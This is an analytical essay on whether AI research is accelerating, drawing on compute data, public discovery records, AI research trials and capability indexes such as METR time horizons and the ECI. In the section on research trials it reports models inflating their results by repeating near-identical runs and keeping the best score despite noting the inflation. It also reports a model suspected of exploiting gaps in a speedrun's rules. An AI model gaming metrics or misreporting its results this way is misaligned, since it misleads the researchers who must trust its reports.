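A supply shortage could have raised rents even if AI had not become more useful. Memory prices rose sharply in early 2026, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations. Labs also renewed leases on older chips that would otherwise have returned to the market.

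The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If supply had shrunk while demand stayed the same, sales would have fallen as prices rose. Demand must therefore have grown even faster than supply, although the supply problems probably made the price rise larger.

Strong demand for computing doesn't show that research has accelerated. Part of it came from people making images and videos, and part from labs spending investors' money on chips in the hope of building valuable models later. Tunguz (2026) links a widening price gap between newer and older chips to the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February. But the memory shortage was disrupting the market at the same time, so the timing alone isn't enough to separate the two causes.

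The price of computing can fall because supply increases, even when no model has become less capable, as happened in November. After the US tightened rules on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, some Asian data centers lost expected customers and offered their capacity to American customers instead. The price of a B300 fell by 7% from the end of October.

Exchanges plan to offer computing futures, which would let traders agree today on a price for a later date. If the contracts ran far enough ahead, their prices would show whether traders expected the shortage to last. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reported that regulators had not yet approved the contracts.

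### What chip, power and spending data can show

Chips, data centers and power connections are much harder to hide than algorithms, so outsiders can estimate how fast computing capacity is growing. Epoch AI makes such estimates from financial reports and analysts' estimates for the main chip designers, and converts each chip into H100 equivalents. About 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running.

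Capital spending is easier to find but less precise. The largest cloud companies had been increasing theirs by about 70% a year. If each dollar also buys 30% more computation than the year before, the capacity they buy grows about 2.2-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was 84% higher than a year earlier, according to Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?*. Some of that increase may reflect higher prices for memory and servers, which raise spending without adding computation.

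Outsiders can estimate a single lab's computing stock from the power capacity of its data centers. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated from these figures, and from the power needs of the chips OpenAI probably used, that the company had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, then 400,000, then 1.7 million. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At $2 an hour per H100, that would pay for about 900,000 of them running all year, which is consistent with a stock that grew from 400,000 to 1.7 million.

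These estimates can help rule out computing as the cause of an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope on which a tenfold increase in training compute corresponds to about 15 more points on the ECI. Suppose a lab's score had been rising 15 points a year while its training compute grew fourfold a year, and the score then began rising 30 points a year. Compute alone would explain the change only if its growth had jumped from fourfold to 40-fold a year. A lab could manage that once by moving chips from other work to one large training run, but repeating it every year would require an expansion that outsiders would almost certainly notice.

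Worldwide totals are less useful for this purpose, because a lab can get more chips by taking a larger share of the existing supply. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped labs together probably used less than half. Outsiders also can't see how a lab divides its chips between serving customers and doing research and training. If a lab's total grows fourfold but the share serving customers rises from 25% to 50%, the amount left for research and training grows only about 2.7-fold.

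Data on computing also can't reveal better algorithms, because a lab that learns to train the same model with half the computation still has the same chips and power connections. Outsiders can infer such gains only when capabilities rise faster than the growth in computing explains, and they need good capability scores to do so.

Outsiders could find it easier to tell whether AI development is accelerating if the labs run short of extra chips, because added computing could then explain less of any speed-up. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and after that their capacity could grow little faster than chip production.

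## Public records of discoveries and AI research trials

Chips, power and spending are inputs to AI research. Some fields also keep dated public records of results, such as software flaws found, open problems solved and speed records broken. If AI makes discovery faster, these records should eventually show it.

In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, which collects public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. They found a sharp acceleration in security, a likely one in mathematics and no clear one in algorithms. Of the three fields, algorithms is the closest to AI research, so the records most relevant to a takeoff changed least.

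### Looking for a change of slope

Cunningham and Rush plotted each series and checked whether discoveries had begun to arrive faster. They chose January 2026 as the point when AI's effects might become visible. They mostly ignored whether anyone had credited AI with a discovery.

The number of discoveries credited to AI is a poor guide because many people don't mention the tools they used. Suppose a project that used to find 10 flaws a year now finds 30, and the reports credit AI with five. Counting only those five would miss most of the increase of 20. Announcements are also a poor guide. METR warned in July that reports of AI breakthroughs in optimization are biased toward successes.

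A steeper slope doesn't show what caused it. The method also needs a long series with many entries, and several of the records are too sparse. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain despite their checks.

### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into or disrupt a system. Software makers usually publish an entry for each one they confirm. The table gives the study's counts for cURL (a widely used tool for transferring data), OpenSSL (which encrypts internet traffic), the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products. The rates assume each project continued at the same pace for the rest of the year.

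| | All of 2025 | 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | about 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | about 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | about 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | about 2.5 times | 26 |

In its reports, Microsoft credits AI with finding only about 1% of the flaws, but the company said in July that AI was helping defenders find more of them. The July 8 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also noted a spike in disclosures after Claude Mythos.

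The rise has since steepened. By early August, the US national database had listed as many vulnerabilities for 2026 as for all of 2025. By mid-November it had listed more than 100,000 for the year, over twice the 2025 figure, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026).

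The danger has grown more slowly than these counts. The security firm VulnCheck found that newly reported vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while those that attackers were known to be exploiting rose only 10%. Part of the difference may be due to delay, since exploitation can follow disclosure by months or years. Clubic reported that the exploited share was still near 1.4% in November. A steady share of a fast-growing total means that attackers are exploiting more flaws, so the gap between the two growth rates may be closing.

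Many of the new finds are also minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. But minor finds account for only part of the rise, because flaws with higher ratings also increased, from two in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026.

The effect of spending is harder to separate out. Anthropic announced in April that it would donate up to $100 million in credits for using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws, and other labs have similar programs. If spending on searches rises tenfold, the number of flaws found could rise fivefold even though each dollar finds half as many. The cost of finding a flaw of a given severity would be a better measure, but the public databases don't record it.

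### Mathematics

Mathematicians are writing more papers. In July 2026 they posted 743 papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, to the arXiv website, up from 377 in January and an average of 368 a month in 2025. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026).

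More papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that growth in the number of papers had sped up only slightly in most fields and that papers contained no more theorems than before. Brand also had AI models check 4,800 proofs, reasoning that if authors were using AI to review their work, fewer errors that AI can catch should remain. The error rate had, if anything, risen in 2025. Most of his evidence comes from before the jump in combinatorics, so it doesn't rule out a more recent acceleration.

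Lists of open problems provide a stricter test, because someone has already judged that the problems matter. The mathematician Ben Green has kept a list of 100 since 2018. Mathematicians solved 13 between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the eight months after his December 2025 revision, people or AI systems settled two more and half of another. GPT-5.4 Pro helped with one, and an OpenAI model produced the half solution. If solutions arrived independently at the old rate, the chance of three or more in eight months would be about one in eight, counting the half as a whole, so the list alone was weak evidence of acceleration.

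Paul Erdős left many more problems, and the number of solutions appears to have risen sharply in 2026, with many of them credited to AI. But Cunningham and Rush had to guess when each problem was solved from the years of the papers cited on a website. The site's maintainer warns against using it to measure how fast people solve problems. Their data also show an unexplained increase in 2024.

In August, the best-known lists of unsolved problems had too few solutions to show a trend. Only one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, chosen in 2000, had been solved. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. This is half of another Millennium problem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues describe the work in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*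 (November 2026). In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

This is much stronger evidence that AI has accelerated mathematics than anything available in August. However, the Riemann hypothesis appears on three of the lists in the study, so one proof changes three series. Labs also deliberately choose famous problems, so these lists are a poor sample of mathematics as a whole. The dates partly reflect when companies decide to publish. For example, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6, as Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff note in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026).

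Even a real acceleration in mathematics does not necessarily mean that AI development has accelerated. As with the Remote Labor Index, steady improvement in AI can bring many problems within reach at about the same time, producing a burst of solutions.

### Algorithms

The most useful of the seven algorithm series is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The task is a small-scale version of the main phase of training at a frontier lab. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to METR's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*. Developers have also used contributions from the competition in frontier-scale models.

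Whether this series has accelerated depends on the starting point. Progress was fast in 2024, when contributors were mostly catching up with known methods. It nearly stopped from January to August 2025 and has been regular since. Only five contributions in the records are credited to AI, and together they account for a fairly small share of the total gain. Cunningham and Rush acknowledge that people may have used AI without mentioning it when progress resumed.

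The other series show no clear acceleration either:

- In a competition to train an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. Human contributors had made improvements of similar size before.
- The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale since 2013, measured on fixed hardware. None of the gains is credited to AI.
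- Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning and scheduling problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four annual releases from 2022 to 2025. The 2026 release may be different.

Cunningham and Rush found the lack of acceleration puzzling. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported new records on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost. One problem was to write a program that speeds up AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The AI's program was more than 15% faster than the best human one. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, expert engineers thought the AI's program used a similar strategy to the best human versions but executed it better.

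The essay distinguishes shallow improvements like this from deep ones, which introduce a new idea. Its main example of a deep one is Muon, a training method that human researchers developed in the nanoGPT competition. Muon cut the time by 21% in one step.

METR also tested six models on nanoGPT directly. Each started from the 78th record and could spend up to $10,000 a run. METR estimated how much an agent could spend before it cost more than human labor for the same progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives results from $0 to $3,300, with only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 well above zero. The agents were therefore cost-effective at first, but they soon ran out of cheap improvements.

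Newer models may find deeper improvements. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a trial on CIFAR-10, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their speedup by shortening the training schedule, while Claude Fable introduced new ideas. The competition had not accepted Fable's record when METR published its study, and there were concerns that the model had exploited gaps in the rules.

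### Why some fields sped up more

Cunningham and Rush suggest four explanations for the differences between fields, without choosing among them.

People may have spent more on AI in some fields. This explanation fits security, where companies have money and a strong reason to look for flaws before attackers do. It fits the nanoGPT competition less well, since the study quotes Jerry Tworek remarking on how many tokens people had already used there with little result.

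Some kinds of discovery may also be easier for AI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could do days or weeks of expert work where progress is easy to verify. Security flaws and speed records are both easy to check, so the difference between security and algorithms more likely comes from the number of opportunities left. A large program may contain hundreds of unrelated flaws, and finding one doesn't make the others harder to find. Speed records get harder to beat, because each must improve on the last and people have already made the easy improvements.

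Secrecy is another possible explanation. Companies usually report flaws they find in public software so that someone can fix them, but a lab that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it from competitors. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both announced internal efficiency gains from AI, and they may have made many more. Anthropic has also limited how much Claude Fable 5 helps with developing frontier models, so outsiders can't use its full abilities to set public records. Secrecy is the most troubling explanation for an outsider trying to detect a research feedback loop, because the public record would stay flat even if the labs were speeding up.

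Finally, the data may be worse in some fields. If dates are wrong by a year or two, a sharp rise gets spread over several years and looks gradual. This could hide an acceleration in mathematics, but it can't explain the flat trend in Stockfish, whose data are unusually good. A third party plays 20,000 games with every development version against the same opponent. The program is also open source, so its developers have little reason for secrecy. The flat trend suggests that AI had not yet made this kind of optimization much faster, at least at the level of effort people were putting in.

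### Giving AI a research project

Outsiders can also directly test how well AI does research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, called SDPO, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each model received 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

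Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a more generous count, but it made training much slower and seems to have relied on existing techniques. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, though this result may understate what Anthropic's own researchers can get from the model, given the limits on its help with AI development.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores, which raises the reported result even if a method is useless. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level. Both models' transcripts included statements that the repeats would inflate their scores. Human researchers had to check everything, which uses up some of the time AI is supposed to save.

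By the time Epoch AI finished the test, newer models had come out whose training data probably included SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments, so part of the difficulty was in making the idea work.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without giving them a score to improve. They took the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that the nature of the data had changed. Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional money for experiments, and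 had to write a paper on each topic. An author of each original paper then graded the result.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, but they lacked judgment. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and argued that no such method could work. AI reviewers repeatedly criticized the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

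Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, although Sol spent its whole budget in just over two days. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators for predictions. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Most also expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents did not.

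Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and they had their own preferred answers. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the lead researchers, are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They disclose this and have published the reviews, along with the agents' logs from the project whose original paper is now public. The failures were serious enough that a more sympathetic grader would probably have reached the same verdicts. But the result doesn't show whether the agents failed mainly at choosing a direction or at following it through. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a later benchmark, helps separate the two by giving the agent a direction chosen by the original paper's author.

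Trials like these show what AI could do at one time, so an outsider looking for acceleration needs to repeat them. Each round requires a new question, because later models may have read the answer to the old one. A rise from 15% to 40% could then mean that models had improved or that the new question was easier. Running older models on the new question would help distinguish these possibilities, if those models are still available.

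### How weak researchers can be useful assistants

The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that AI research trials measure the wrong thing. Nobody knows how to train a model to have good research ideas, partly because it can take months to find out whether an idea was good. But labs can train models to write code from instructions, run experiments, look for bugs and flag runs that go wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and doing them faster lets the researcher learn sooner whether an idea works.

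An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a researcher needs ten days to test an idea and AI can't help choose what to test:

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, debugging and checking code | 6 days | 1.5 days |
| Waiting for experiments | 3 days | 3 days |
| Deciding what to try next | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 10 days | 5.5 days |

The researcher now tests ideas 1.8 times as fast, although the AI would fail any trial of independent research. A whole lab would gain less if its chips were already busy.

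OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labor, in which agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and people remain central to the research. Outsiders can see a little of this help in public code. The July 31 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports evidence of uplift from AI in the repository for OpenAI's Codex.

The essay's title is an overstatement, however. In the example, even if AI made coding a hundred times as fast, each test would still take just over four days, so the researcher could never work more than 2.5 times as fast. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a companion essay to the study by Kirgis and colleagues, makes this argument using Amdahl's law, under which the overall gain is limited by the steps that a technology doesn't speed up. According to this companion essay, rapid progress is likely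 on tasks with measurable results, such as making models run more efficiently, but is unlikely to lead to explosive progress on its own.

The failed trials are therefore evidence against a takeoff in which AI has already replaced human researchers. But they are compatible with labs moving perhaps twice as fast because their researchers have better AI assistants. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of it is improving measurable scores, agents that failed both projects could still contribute a great deal.

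## Published capability scores

A trial of independent research covers only a few models, and each round needs a new question. To measure a trend, an outsider needs tests that researchers repeat on every major model. The best-known public records of such tests are METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both rose faster after reasoning models appeared in 2024, but confirming another change in speed from these records can take most of a year.

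### How METR computes a time horizon

To find out how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours.

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, gives examples of how long tasks take. Spotting which of several files probably contains a password takes seconds. Writing a short program to process a table of data takes minutes. Repairing a partly scrambled neural network takes about eight hours.

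Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success at each task length. One way to write it is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/k).

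Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, and an 80% horizon of about one hour, according to Todd. That makes k about 0.56. On this curve, the model would succeed at 56% of eight-hour tasks and 32% of 48-hour tasks. Because the curve is flat, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. If the model succeeded at 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, its 50% horizon would be about 17 hours.

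In the next table, the values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the task set in January. The range for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR corrected another mistake in March, so its current figures differ somewhat from the January ones.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
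| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours or more | beyond the reliable range |

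GPT-5's original result was 2 hours and 17 minutes. The model had not changed, but the new tasks raised its horizon by 55%. They also changed the measured speed of progress:

| Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 196 days means growth of about 3.6-fold a year, while doubling every 89 days means about 17-fold. An observer has to compare speeds on the same set of tasks, because comparing the old figure for 2023 onward with the new one would suggest an acceleration that came mostly from the change of tasks.

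### How the ECI combines many tests

Most tests are informative for only a year or two, since early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. The ECI joins many such tests into one scale with a statistical model from educational testing. The model assigns each AI system an ability C and each test a difficulty D and a steepness a, and predicts the score as:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

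Suppose two tests both have a steepness of 0.1, but one has a difficulty of 140 and the other 160:

| AI model's ability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 12% |
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 160 | 88% | 50% |
| 170 | 95% | 73% |

Ten points of ability add 23 percentage points to some scores and only seven to others, so equal progress can look very different on different tests. Researchers start with the scores and use a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all of them at once. They can then compare two AI models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

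The zero and the size of a point on Epoch AI's scale are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. An outside estimate for Mythos Preview was about 161, though Todd heard that this was slightly too high.

Anthropic's own version, the AECI, also includes tests that only Anthropic can run. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while math drives the upper end of the ECI. He gives the AECI more weight for detecting a research feedback loop because AI research depends more on coding and agent skills than on math.

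### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI checked four records for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several math tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test. It fitted eight curves to each, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. One of the eight was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

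A flexible curve can fit past scores closely by following their random ups and downs. Epoch AI therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted scores it had not seen. It fitted each curve to only the early models' scores, measured the errors over the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It also reran the analysis with the data arranged in four ways, one of which filled in a value for every day between record-setting models so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

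The pair of lines predicted best overall on three of the four records. Reasoning models jumped ahead once and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. When Epoch AI checked whether leaving out a single model or a short stretch of data would change the ranking, several upward-bending curves did nearly as well. The scores are good evidence that progress accelerated, but we can't tell from them whether it settled at a new constant speed or was still accelerating.

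On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Labs have recently focused their reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on other settings, so the resulting skills may help less on WeirdML. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so this comparison could easily have missed a real change of slope.

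The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain, because reasoning models brought several changes within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computation on each answer. These changes could have happened without AI accelerating AI research. The boost from them may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, which put recent growth at about tenfold a year, predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. There was no sign of a slowdown by April 2026, when Mythos arrived.

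This episode also shows how long confirmation takes. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* noted that the trend might have accelerated since 2024, but the evidence came from only six models. Epoch AI's test came more than a year later.

### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 fits a straight line to the AECI scores of its leading models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, scored 5.8 points above the line, a level the line would reach about five months later. Opus 4.7 followed nine days after Mythos Preview and scored only 1.0 point above the line, which is within the usual error.

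It is hard to turn this jump into a speed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two of Anthropic's estimates, which differ in the model at which the new trend begins:

| Start of the new trend | Earlier speed | Later speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 |

The estimated speed-up more than doubles if the break moves by one model, because so few scores come after it. The announcement date also matters. By the essay's reading of Anthropic's chart, Mythos scored about eight points more than Opus 4.6 and arrived two months later, a pace of 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced it after four months, the pace would have been 24 points a year.

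Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. The company gave outside reviewers more detail than it published, so the public largely has to take this explanation on trust.

An unusually large training run could also explain Mythos's score. One outside estimate, which the essay calls speculative, puts Mythos's training compute close to Epoch AI's long-term trend for the field, but that could still have been a large increase for Anthropic. Mythos reportedly belongs to a new tier of larger models, so the result for Opus 4.7 fits this explanation. If Anthropic had found a method that improved all its models equally, Opus 4.7 would probably have been further above the line too.

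Todd adds that models may have begun to learn general skills such as planning and correcting their own mistakes. A model that can manage a task that takes several weeks might then need little more skill to manage one that takes several months, and scores on long tasks would keep accelerating. One of his readers objected that a junior programmer who handles such tasks well can't necessarily lead a large project for years.

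The choice of index also affects the size of the jump. When Anthropic's scores are converted to the public scale, Mythos falls roughly on the trend for the whole field. Anthropic may therefore have been catching up with its competitors, as Todd suggested. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points to a possible error in the conversion. Catching up also still requires a company to move faster than before.

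In April, the evidence supported a larger model and human research as explanations for faster progress better than it supported a research feedback loop. Later models made a one-time jump less likely. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports estimates, which include Anthropic's unreleased models, that the company has progressed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

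### How long a speed-up takes to show

Suppose the rate at which Anthropic's scores rise doubles from 13.6 to 27.2 points a year. New scores would then exceed the old trend by an additional 13.6 points each year. If individual models typically scatter around the trend by 2 points (an assumed figure), a gap of 4 points would be unusual enough to notice. That gap would take about 3.5 months to open (4/13.6 of a year).

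Smaller speed-ups take much longer to notice:

| New speed compared with the old | Growth of the gap | Time until the gap is 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.7 points a year | 18 months |
| 1.5 times | 6.8 points a year | 7 months |
| 2 times | 13.6 points a year | 3.5 months |
| 3 times | 27.2 points a year | 1.8 months |

These times assume that the observer knows the old trend exactly and that a new model comes out just when the gap reaches 4 points. Neither is likely, so the real delays would be longer. A 4-point gap can also be a false alarm. If the scatter follows a bell curve, about one model in 44 will score at least 4 points above the trend by chance. Someone who checks 20 models a year therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm that year.

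Mythos easily passed the 4-point mark, but a one-time jump would have passed it too. To tell a jump from a new slope, the observer has to see whether the gap keeps growing, by comparing an early model's gap with a later model's. Each gap has a scatter of 2 points, so the difference between them has a scatter of about 2.8 points, the square root of 2² + 2². A change of twice that size, 5.7 points, takes another five months at the doubled speed, which brings the total to 8.5 months. More models at each end would shorten the wait, because their random errors partly cancel out.

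Outsiders also see each model late. If a lab uses its models for two months before release and testers need another month, the first warning comes about 6.5 months after a speedup begins, and confirmation comes after 11.5 months. By then, a lab moving at double speed would have made as much progress as used to take it almost two years. A month for testing is realistic for METR, which published its Mythos result on May 8. Its evaluations take at least one to two weeks, and it skips some models. Companies could remove most of this extra delay by reporting the scores of their best internal models on fixed dates.

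### When models outgrow the tests

METR's January 2026 revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of the 31 in timed trials, and METR estimated the length of the other 26. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated. When a model succeeds at almost everything, its horizon depends on a few long tasks, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

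Saturation makes acceleration hard to see, because a model that is slightly too good for the test gets almost the same score as one that is far too good. It also removes a form of reassurance. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) explains that a low score used to show a concrete limit on what a model could do, which a nearly perfect score can't.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus argues that the alarm about saturation was exaggerated, because METR's tasks are too easy only at the 50% success rate and models still have plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%. He is right that 80% results remain usable for longer. Todd had calculated that Mythos should have an 80% horizon of about six hours if its lead on the AECI was real. The result was 3.1 hours, about half that, so the jump was probably smaller on METR's tasks than on Anthropic's index.

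Time horizons at very high success rates are less useful. On the curve for Opus 4.6, the 99% horizon would be about ten seconds, but that figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR says that measuring it reliably would require many more very short tasks, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The other remedy is to add harder tasks. In November 2026 METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended ones. Such revisions can change the measured trend, as the one in January did. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

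### Artificial tasks and doubtful human times

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizon is too flawed to support any conclusion. In the original study, no model succeeded at even 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which are more like real work. Of the 35 groups of tasks Witkin could identify in the main collection, 21 were public and 11 of those came with solutions, so models may have memorized some answers. The human times are also doubtful because METR paid its outside testers by the hour, with bonuses for speed, and its own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than these testers on problems from METR's software.

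METR replies that the trend can hold even if every horizon is wrong by a factor of ten. Witkin objects that the errors probably vary with task length, because expert knowledge may save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose an expert really needs a minute for a one-minute task but only one hour for a ten-hour task. Progress from the first task to the second is then 5.9 doublings instead of 9.2, and a measured doubling time of 131 days becomes about 205 days.

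Witkin's objection could greatly change the estimated speed of progress, but it weakens claims of acceleration less. If the exaggeration grows steadily with task length, the ratio between earlier and later speeds stays the same. The exaggeration would create a false acceleration only if it grew more sharply beyond a certain length.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested part of this disagreement by reanalyzing METR's data while treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower than it is, which is the opposite of Witkin's concern.

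Another objection is that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the test trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is a more serious challenge than a constant error because it concerns the rate of improvement. But four months at one company is a short record, and staff may give AI messier work as it improves, which would hold down the success rate.

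### Work that a computer can check

Software can score the answers to all of METR's original tasks. Reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success, so labs can improve quickly at this kind of work. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own finding, since the three records that accelerated mostly cover programming and math.

The tasks METR added in November support this concern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgment, as does choosing a research direction.

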